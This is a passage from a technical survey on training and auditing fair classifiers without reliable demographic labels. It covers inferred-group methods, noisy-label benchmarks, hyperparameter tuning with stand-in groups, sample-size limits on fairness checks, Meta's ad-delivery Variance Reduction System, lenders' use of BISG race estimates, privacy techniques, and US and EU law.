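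The method then removes from every feature the part that a linear regression can predict from the membership probabilities. Finally, it trains a logistic regression with a penalty on the covariance between these probabilities and the predictions. With two groups, this penalty is proportional to the size of the weighted estimate of demographic disparity.

The clusters matched the real groups only loosely. For a random pair of people from different groups, the probabilities ranked them correctly 70% of the time for sex on Adult, 62% for race on COMPAS and 57% for sex on a heart rhythm dataset. Chance would be 50% in each case. The method doesn't ensure that the clusters represent sex or race, since people also cluster by age or income.

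The table shows results on test data with $\lambda=0.3$: accuracy, then the equalized odds gap, then demographic disparity.

| | Adult | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 85.6%, 0.046, 0.089 | 68.1%, 0.242, 0.171 |
| Real groups | 84.5%, 0.040, 0.058 | 67.4%, 0.154, 0.122 |
| Inferred groups | 83.7%, 0.025, 0.058 | 67.8%, 0.130, 0.132 |

The last figures are not comparable with the others, even though inferred groups appear to work as well as real ones. For their own method, Lin and Booth replaced demographic disparity with a difference between the *inferred* groups. This measure gives more weight to people whose cluster is clearer. Their curves of error against $\lambda$ use the same measure. The curves show that the penalty reduces the difference it was designed to reduce, but they provide little evidence about disparity between men and women or between Black and white defendants.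 Lin and Booth warn that errors in the inferred groups may limit the protection for the real ones.

One of their suggestions could make this worse. A developer may choose which feature to infer the groups from by trying each and keeping whichever gives the smallest difference between the inferred groups. A feature unrelated to the sensitive attribute could easily be chosen, since groups formed at random hardly differ.

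### Fourteen classifiers with wrong group labels

*When Fair Classification Meets Noisy Protected Attributes* (Ghosh, Kvitca and Wilson, 2023) compared 14 classifiers under the same conditions. Two had no fairness constraint, and seven were ordinary fair classifiers that assume correct group labels. Three were designed to tolerate wrong labels: the two robust methods of Wang, Guo and colleagues and one by Mozannar and colleagues. The last two, ARL and DRO, used no group labels.

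The four tasks were to predict public health insurance coverage, employment, law school admission and the readmission of diabetes patients. Ghosh and colleagues reversed each person's recorded sex with a probability ranging from 10% to 90%. They trained every classifier on 80% of the data and tested it on the rest using people's real sex, repeating this ten times for each setting.

The methods designed for wrong labels did not consistently beat the ordinary ones. Both robust methods had poor accuracy whether or not labels were wrong, and the one based on soft assignments was also unstable. The method of Mozannar and colleagues, ARL, and two ordinary fair classifiers did consistently well. One of the ordinary classifiers reweights people before training so that group and outcome are unrelated. The other turns the fairness constraint into a series of weighted classification problems.

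Three of the classifiers have a setting that controls the trade-off between accuracy and fairness or privacy. Changing this setting did not meaningfully affect their stability or their resistance to wrong labels. Adjusting the fairness weight is therefore unlikely to fix a method that performs badly with poor group data.

The ordinary classifiers may have succeeded on some of these tasks because there was little unfairness to remove. When half the sex labels are reversed at random, they contain no information about sex. The reweighting method then gives everyone nearly the same weight, so it cannot account for any fairness in the result. On the law school and diabetes data, even the unconstrained classifiers had nearly equal odds.

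The fairness measure could also hide unfairness, because it averages the signed differences in true positive rate and false positive rate. If women's true positive rate is 20 points lower than men's and their false positive rate is 20 points higher, the average is zero, although the model is far from equalized odds.

ARL matched methods that use group labels on three of the four datasets. Ghosh and colleagues still advise against using ARL without any demographic records, because a developer needs those records to check whether it works on a particular task and whether it keeps working after the population changes.

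### Tuning without group records

Choosing $\lambda$ is part of a wider problem. Fairness methods also have learning rates, stopping times and other hyperparameters, settings that the developer fixes before training. Methods that need no group labels for training often need them to choose these settings. Veldanda, Brugere and colleagues (2023), in *Hyper-parameter Tuning for Fair Classification without Sensitive Attribute Access*, proposed a way around this, called Antigone, in which misclassified people stand in for the disadvantaged group. It has three steps:

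1. Train several ordinary classifiers with different settings. Each one divides the validation data into people it classifies correctly and people it gets wrong.
2. Keep the classifier for which these two sets differ most in their average features, such as the average image.
3. Treat the misclassified people as the disadvantaged group and the rest as the advantaged group, and use these labels to tune the fairness method.

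Ordinary classifiers trained to recognise blond hair in CelebA often failed on blond men. Among blond people, men made up 4% of those classified correctly and 65% of those classified wrongly. If the mislabelled people were typical of their real group, then by the shrinkage rule of Lamy and colleagues, the gap between the stand-in groups would be $1-0.04-0.35=0.61$ times the gap between men and women. The model with the smallest gap between the stand-in groups would then also have the smallest true gap. The second step has a similar justification. Mixing the groups shrinks the difference between their average features by the same factor, so the largest difference indicates the least mixing.

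But the stand-in groups cannot satisfy this assumption exactly, because their members were selected for being classified correctly or incorrectly. If the developer evaluates the classifier that created the groups, its true positive rate is 100% among the people it classified correctly and zero among the others. The measured gap is therefore 100 points, regardless of the actual gap between men and women. Other models that make similar mistakes will also look extremely unfair. Tuning therefore favours models that fix the first classifier's mistakes, which helps the disadvantaged group only if its members account for many of them.

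Veldanda and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption fails, and they do not claim the guarantees that depend on it. Their method also handles only two groups, and a developer cannot choose which attribute the groups represent. If the mistakes come mainly from incorrect records, the stand-in groups do not correspond to any particular group of people.

They tested Antigone with Just Train Twice, which trains a classifier, gives more weight to the people it misclassified, and trains again. They chose the fairest model within each band of validation accuracy, once using the stand-in groups and once using people's real sex. Each cell gives the result with stand-in groups first, then with real groups. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of sex and hair colour.

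| Validation accuracy | Demographic disparity | True positive rate gap | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 94% to 95% | 15.0, 14.9 | 30.1, 30.4 | 59.0%, 62.1% |
| 92% to 93% | 11.1, 11.2 | 20.2, 16.9 | 68.1%, 72.5% |
| 90% to 91% | 8.3, 8.4 | 13.1, 6.8 | 63.1%, 78.6% |

Ordinary training gave 95.8% accuracy, a disparity of 18.6 points, a true positive rate gap of 46.4 points and a worst-group accuracy of 38.7%, so tuning with stand-ins achieved most of the improvement. For demographic disparity, it made no difference which groups the researchers used. For true positive rates, not knowing the groups made no difference at the top of the curve but worsened results by 6 points at the bottom, where the developer asks for the most fairness.

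Antigone also helped ARL, which was originally tuned for overall performance. On Adult, at a validation accuracy of 83% to 83.5%, tuning with the stand-ins raised worst-group accuracy from 54% to 66%, compared with 67% for tuning with real groups.

### How small a gap a sample can confirm

Stand-ins can help to choose a model, but a developer who wants to know its true gap needs people whose real group is on record. The precision of the check depends on how many there are. If $\hat\mu_1$ and $\hat\mu_0$ are the acceptance rates among $n_1$ members of group 1 and $n_0$ members of group 0, the standard error of the measured disparity is

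$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{\hat\mu_1(1-\hat\mu_1)}{n_1}+\frac{\hat\mu_0(1-\hat\mu_0)}{n_0}}$$

With groups of 300 and 1,200 people and acceptance rates near 50%, the standard error of the gap is $\sqrt{0.25/300+0.25/1200}$, or about 0.032. A 95% confidence interval extends about twice that far, or about 6 percentage points, in each direction. So even if the measured gap is zero, the sample cannot confirm that a model meets a limit of 4 points.

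| Group 1 | Group 0 | Standard error | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 400 | 0.056 | ±0.110 |
| 300 | 1,200 | 0.032 | ±0.063 |
| 750 | 3,000 | 0.020 | ±0.040 |
| 3,000 | 12,000 | 0.010 | ±0.020 |

With 3,750 people, the bank could confirm that the model met the limit only if the measured gap was zero. With 15,000, it could confirm this whenever the measured gap was below 2 points, so a model with a true gap of 2 points would pass about half the time.

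The standard error depends mostly on the size of the smaller group. Adding more people from group 0 to the sample of 1,500, however many, would reduce it only from 0.032 to 0.029, while dividing the same 1,500 people equally between the groups would reduce it to 0.026. With the original split, acceptance rates near 10% instead of 50% would lower it to 0.019. True positive rates are calculated only from people who would repay. If they make up half of each group, the standard error for 300 and 1,200 people rises to 0.046.

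These figures assume a representative sample, and adding more volunteers would not make it one.

### Why tuning and checking need different people

When many models are compared, the smallest measured gap tends to understate that model's true gap. Suppose a bank trains 20 models, each with a true gap of 8 points, and measures them on the 1,500 people above. If the measurement errors were independent, the smallest measured gap would be about 2 points on average. On new samples, the chosen model's measured gap would average 8 points. In practice, models trained with similar fairness weights make similar decisions about the same people, so their measurement errors are correlated and the understatement is smaller.

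The problem is worse if the labelled people were also used in training, because the optimiser can then fit thousands of parameters to their particular mix of features. This happened when Gupta and colleagues removed almost all of a gap on the training data but widened it on new data.

Tuning on a gap estimated from a large unlabelled dataset avoids most of this random error but not the systematic error. If the estimator misses more of the gap for some models than for others, the bank will tend to choose a model with a large undetected gap, and more unlabelled data will not correct this.

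The bank therefore has to divide its labelled people into one set to fit the group predictor, one to choose the weight, and one for a final check. Because group records are scarce, this makes the check less precise. If the bank divides 1,500 people equally, the check has 100 members of group 1 and 400 of group 0, and its margin of error grows from 6 points to 11. Lin and Booth correctly chose all settings on 70% of the data and kept the rest for the final evaluation, although they measured disparity between inferred groups.

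*The Role of Uncertainty in Assessing the Fairness of Machine Learning Models* (Panero, Wit and Scutari, 2026) suggests using the bootstrap to find out how much the result depends on the sample. The bootstrap imitates new samples by drawing people from the existing one with replacement. For each new sample, the developer separates training from validation data, then draws repeatedly from the training data, trains a model each time, and measures its fairness and accuracy on the validation data. This gives a cloud of points for each weight instead of a single point on a curve.

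The developer can then choose the weight at which few points exceed the limit. Panero and colleagues recommend penalizing points above the limit more heavily than points below it, because a model that is fairer than required only loses some accuracy, while one that is too unfair may be illegal to use. They also warn that a fairness penalty pulls a model's coefficients towards zero and can make their confidence intervals too narrow, so a narrow interval is weak evidence of fairness.

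Their procedure assumes that everyone's group is recorded. A developer with a small auxiliary set would also have to resample that set and refit the group predictor in every round, or the cloud would leave out the errors in estimating the groups. The bootstrap also doesn't replace the final check. If a model fails that check and the bank adjusts the weight in response, the people in the check become part of the tuning data, and the next model must be checked on new people.

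## Use in practice, privacy and law

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, uses estimates of people's race to guide the delivery of live advertising. US lenders use similar estimates mostly to test models and choose between them. Both practices raise questions about privacy and about whether the law allows an organisation to act on a guess about someone's race.

### Meta's advertising system

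In June 2022 the US government sued Meta, alleging mainly that the algorithms that chose who saw housing ads relied partly on legally protected characteristics (U.S. Department of Justice case summary, *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc., f/k/a Facebook, Inc. (S.D.N.Y.)*). Meta denied liability but settled, paid a penalty of $115,054 and agreed to build the Variance Reduction System (VRS). It launched the system for US housing ads in January 2023 and voluntarily added employment and credit ads that October (Austin, 2023, *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts*).

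The system compares the people who could see an ad with those who do. Let $e_g$ be group $g$'s share of the eligible audience, which consists of everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting, weighted by how many ads of any kind they saw in the past 30 days. Let $d_g$ be the group's share of the ad's impressions, meaning the times it appeared on someone's screen. The variance, in Meta's use of the word, is

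$$V=\tfrac12\sum_g|e_g-d_g|$$

If men make up half of the eligible audience but receive 40% of the impressions, the variance is 10%. The variance is zero when each group's share of impressions equals its share of the eligible audience, which is a form of demographic parity.

*Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) describes how Meta tracks ad impressions by sex and race. Meta takes users' sex from their profiles and estimates race with BISG, using a 50% threshold to turn probabilities into labels. Each time an ad collects another $k$ impressions, the system counts them by group, adds random noise to the counts and updates the ad's running totals.

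The noise provides differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one record can affect a result. Its standard deviation is

$$\sigma=\frac{\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}}{\varepsilon}$$

where smaller values of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ give stronger protection. With invented values of $\varepsilon=0.5$ and $\delta=0.00001$, the noise is about 10 impressions per batch. If a batch contains 100 impressions, the accumulated noise is about 3% of the total after 1,000 impressions and 1% after 10,000. The formula covers a change of one impression, so a person who sees the same ad many times gets weaker protection.

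A program called the controller then adjusts the ad's bids in the auctions that determine which ad a user sees. It uses a numerical summary of the user's activity and the sign of each group's current deviation to decide whether to raise the bid. In the fuller version, it lowers any bid it does not raise. Separate controllers for sex and race vote on each decision.

Meta trains the controllers on simulated auctions. Suppose women have received too few impressions of an ad, and the next ten go to seven women and three men. The reward is $7-3=4$, plus noise. A neural network gives each of the ten users a number and is trained to make the numbers add up to the reward. Over many batches, it learns to give women positive numbers and men negative ones. The controller never receives an individual's sex or race, but the reward trains it to infer them from the user's activity.

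The system therefore uses the estimates of group membership twice, in training the controller and in live bidding. Timmaraju and colleagues classify the system as post-processing because it adjusts the ranking of ads without changing the underlying prediction models. The controller is still a working example of training on estimated group membership.

### Reported compliance and an outside test

In a two-week experiment, the fuller version reduced the number of housing ads with a variance above 10% by 76% for sex and 54% for estimated race. The settlement then set targets for the share of housing ads within each limit. The consultancy Guidehouse, an outside reviewer that Meta proposed and the government accepted, checked compliance every four months. The table combines figures from Guidehouse's first report and its *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024), for ads with more than 1,000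 impressions.

| Limit on variance | Early 2023 | Target from end of 2023 | May to August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% | 89.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, 5% | 81.6% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, 10% | 77.2% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, 5% | 56.7% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta met every target, including the lower ones that applied in early 2023. But the figures for race are only estimates of the gap. If the controller mainly reached Black users whose surnames and postcodes make BISG label them Black, the reported variance could fall while other Black users still missed out. Guidehouse recalculated the variance from totals that Meta supplied, so its check could not reveal this. Using artificial data, Guidehouse also found that the results were sensitive to the 50% threshold, but it accepted that threshold as standard practice.

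*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports a test that did not depend on BISG. The researchers built audiences from North Carolina voter records, which include race, and chose Black and white voters from different regions so that Meta's regional statistics revealed the race of the people who saw each ad. They ran 36 pairs of identical ads for products such as golf and hair care, and declared one ad in each pair a housing ad to activate the system. In all 18 pairs that tested race, the variance was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it.

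The comparison is partly circular, because Imana and colleagues estimated the eligible audience's make-up by averaging the results of the ads that used the system, so those ads were bound to be close to the estimate. However, the average was 42% Black, and a separate estimate based on the number of voters Meta could match to accounts was 43%. This is good evidence that the system reduced disparities in recorded race, at least for these small campaigns.

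In the same test, the effects were weaker outside housing. Without the system, 60% to 65% of the hair-care ad's impressions went to Black users. The share was 43% to 44% when the researchers declared the ad as housing, and 55% to 60% when they declared it as credit or employment. The settlement's targets did not apply to credit or employment ads.

Across all pairs, the system reduced the number of people an ad reached by an average of 9.8% and raised the cost of reaching them by 12%. In four of six comparisons with the hair-care ad, both groups saw less of it. Ebadolahi (2025), in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, criticises the settlement for allowing such levelling down, which reduces the gap without helping anyone. The measure also counts impressions instead of people, so showing an ad once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman counts as equal.

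The targets give every ad equal weight, however many people see it. The 10% limit for race allows Meta to leave out the largest 19% of ads. Imana and colleagues calculated that these ads accounted for 79% of impressions in a sample of political ads, but they do not claim that Meta left them out.

The privacy measures make outside checks harder. Imana and colleagues say that Meta disclosed neither $k$ nor $\varepsilon$, even to the reviewer. But Guidehouse's report says that the January 2023 compliance agreement defines the privacy parameters, which suggests that the reviewer had access to them.

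According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement*, the court's oversight was to run through June 27, 2026. Unless the parties extended it, the settlement no longer requires Meta to meet the targets or publish the results.

### Lenders' searches for less discriminatory models

Lenders commonly use BISG to check whether a credit model approves some groups less often than others. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026) describes the usual steps. The lender calculates an adverse impact ratio, one group's approval rate divided by another's. In the loan example at the start, the ratio is 55% divided by 75%, or 0.73. If the ratio is low, the lender can look for a less discriminatory alternative, a model that serves the same business purpose with a smaller gap.

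A lender can use the BISG estimate at any stage of this search. It can train many ordinary models and use the estimate only to pick one with a better ratio. It can use the estimate during training, by training a model against an adversary that tries to predict applicants' race. It can also use the estimate after training, to adjust the finished model's outputs. Some argue that a lender may reject a less accurate alternative, so a search does not always lead to a fairer model.

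Lenders also look for features that reveal group membership, and usually remove them. Sharma, who works for the lending company Upstart but says the paper does not describe its practice, proposes a test that uses the same strength of evidence for every group. If $\pi$ is a group's share of applicants and $B$ the required strength, the test flags a feature when the group's share among people with some range of its values reaches

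$$T=\frac{B\pi}{1-\pi+B\pi}$$

With $B=19$, the threshold is 95% for a group that makes up half of applicants and 37% for one that makes up 3%. BISG estimates move the measured shares closer to the group's overall share, so a lender that uses these estimates needs a lower threshold.

Sharma then trains a second model to alter a flagged feature instead of removing it. Its loss is the sum of a measure of how much the altered feature reveals about group membership and a penalty on the size of the change. The lender needs group data to train this model but not to process a new application. In Sharma's tests on artificial and public data, the altered features revealed less about group membership, and using them gave better predictions than removing the flagged features.

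### Estimating shares without identifying people

A group predictor built to measure fairness can also produce a list of people who are probably Black, or probably women. Training with the weighted estimator requires such a list. A company could misuse the list for marketing or discrimination, and a thief could steal it.

Fabris and colleagues argue that quantifiers reduce this risk. In one experiment, two of their methods estimated demographic disparity precisely while classifying individuals poorly.

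For example, suppose half of 10,000 people belong to group 1, and a predictor flags 60% of its members and 40% of everyone else. The predictor is right about any one person only 60% of the time. But an auditor who knows both rates can use them to adjust the number of people flagged and estimate the group's share with a standard error of only 2.5 percentage points, because individual mistakes largely cancel out.

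Poor classification by one method does not formally guarantee privacy, though, because someone with the same auxiliary set could train a better classifier on it. Repeated queries can also expose individuals. If a quantifier reports an average membership probability of 0.300 for 99 people and 0.306 after one more person joins, the total has risen from 29.7 to 30.6, so the new person's probability is 0.9.

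Training weakens the advantage further. An auditor can publish one figure for a large population, but training with a fairness penalty requires working out which scores to raise and which to lower. Even if the penalty uses an adjusted count, calculating its gradient requires the group predictor's output for each person, so the developer still handles guesses about individuals.

### Encrypted and differentially private alternatives

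Using people's real groups, with technical protection, would avoid the errors that come from predicting them. Fabris and colleagues mention proposals for people to disclose their group to a trusted third party or share it in encrypted form.

One way to do the latter is to split each answer into two random-looking numbers and send them to different organisations. Suppose three approved applicants have group values of 1, 0 and 1, and every sum keeps only its last two digits. One organisation receives 37, 82 and 15, and the other receives 64, 18 and 86. Each applicant's two numbers add up to their group value (for example, $37+64=101$, which becomes 1), but neither organisation can work out the value from its own number. The organisations' totals are 34 and 68, which add up to 102. This becomes 2, the number of approved applicants in group 1. Neither organisation learns which applicants they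 are unless the two collude.

This works well for a single audit, but exact answers at every training step would leak information about people's groups. The bank knows each person's score $f_i$, so each exact value of $\sum_i f_i s_i$ gives it an equation in the unknown groups $s_i$. With 1,000 people, 1,000 sufficiently different sets of scores would let it solve for everyone's group. The organisations could prevent this by keeping the intermediate results encrypted and releasing only the finished model, but that would take much more computation.

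They could also add noise to each result for differential privacy. If $M$ is the procedure and $D$ and $D'$ are datasets that differ in one person's record, then for any set of outputs $A$,

$$\Pr[M(D)\in A]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in A]+\delta$$

This guarantee holds whatever else an attacker knows, whereas a quantifier's poor accuracy at classifying individuals may not protect them from an attacker with other information. But the guarantee weakens with repeated use. Simply adding up 1,000 training steps with $\varepsilon=0.01$ each gives $\varepsilon=10$, which allows probabilities to differ by a factor of about 22,000. More careful accounting gives a smaller total, but frequent estimates still require more noise to keep the same protection.

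People can also add the noise themselves, as in the coin-flip survey described earlier. Women answer "female" 75% of the time and men do so 25% of the time, so no answer is more than three times as likely from one sex as from the other. But the survey needs at least four times as many people to estimate a group's share as accurately as direct answers would.

Differential privacy protects the people whose records it covers, but it does not stop anyone from guessing other people's groups. A race predictor trained with perfect privacy for the auxiliary set could still infer a stranger's likely race from their name. Imana and colleagues raise a similar objection to Meta's noise, noting that BISG is public, so anyone who knows a user's surname and postcode can make the same estimate.

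### US credit law

Regulation B, which bars US lenders from asking credit applicants about race, has an exception for self-tests. A lender may ask in order to check its own compliance with the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and can keep the results privileged if it corrects any likely violation. But the privilege covers only new information. The regulation's official commentary excludes analysis of existing loan files, so running BISG on past applications does not qualify.

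US law distinguishes disparate treatment (treating people differently because of a protected characteristic) from disparate impact (using a neutral policy that disproportionately harms one group). Under the "effects test" long described in the commentary on Regulation B, a lender's policy with a disparate impact can be unlawful unless it meets a legitimate business need that the lender cannot reasonably meet as well by less harmful means. This test is the legal reason for lenders to search for less discriminatory models.

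Federal policy turned against this test in 2025. An executive order in April directed agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority. In November the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed removing the effects test from Regulation B and stating that the Act does not recognise disparate-impact claims. For most loans, the federal duty to search for alternatives depends on the outcome of that proposal. Mortgages also fall under the Fair Housing Act, and the Supreme Court upheld disparate-impact claims under that law in 2015. State laws can impose their own duties.

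### The EU exception for sensitive data

EU data protection law prohibits processing data that reveal racial or ethnic origin, religion, health or sexual orientation, with limited exceptions. Sex and age are not on this list, so developers can use them on ordinary legal grounds. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that the prohibition also covers data that reveal sensitive information indirectly, so it would probably apply to predicting a person's ethnic origin from other data.

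Article 10(5) of the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, creates an exception for detecting and correcting bias in high-risk systems, which include most systems that assess people's creditworthiness. A provider may process sensitive data when strictly necessary, under these conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
- The provider limits reuse, applies strong security and privacy measures, and controls who has access.
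- No other party receives the data.
- The provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- The provider's records explain why the processing was necessary.

Under the first condition, a provider could not justify collecting real group records if a quantifier could measure the gap well enough from ordinary data. The failures of training with estimated gaps therefore support using the exception. The duty to delete the data is a problem for a bank, which needs group records again whenever it retrains its model or its applicants change.

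*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) points out that the Act requires efforts to detect and reduce bias but leaves the methods undefined. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the exception to other AI systems and to organisations that use AI systems without developing them. It also proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, which were due to apply from August 2026. A company outside the original exception has to check whether the final amendment covers it.

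### Is training on predicted race unlawful?

Regulation B bars lenders from considering race in any aspect of a credit transaction, except as the law permits or requires. Whether this forbids training on predicted race depends partly on whether training counts as an aspect of the transaction.

Those who consider such training lawful stress that the finished model doesn't receive anyone's race and applies the same formula to every applicant. Race affects only the choice of formula, and a lender cannot look for a less discriminatory model without measuring models' effects by race. They can cite *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a 2009 employment case in which the Supreme Court said that before giving a test, employers may consider how to design it to be fair to all races. In its settlement with Meta, the Justice Department accepted a system that uses estimated race.

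Opponents reply that the penalty changes the formula because of race, to change the results for racial groups. In *Ricci*, the Court ruled against a city that had discarded a promotion test because too few Black candidates had passed. Divol and Gaucher found that the best fair models involve indirect disparate treatment, which gives opponents some support. Sharma defines disparate treatment to include the use of proxies, so replacing recorded race with predicted race would not by itself make the practice lawful.

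A lender that trains several models without group data and uses BISG race predictions only to choose among them is probably in a safer legal position than one that adds a fairness penalty to the training loss. It still chooses partly by racial outcomes, but it can give an ordinary predictive reason for each model's formula. That is harder with a fairness penalty, which can change the weight of every feature according to how it relates to predicted race. People could also object that, because the race predictions contain errors, the penalty can lower the scores of some of those it is meant to help.
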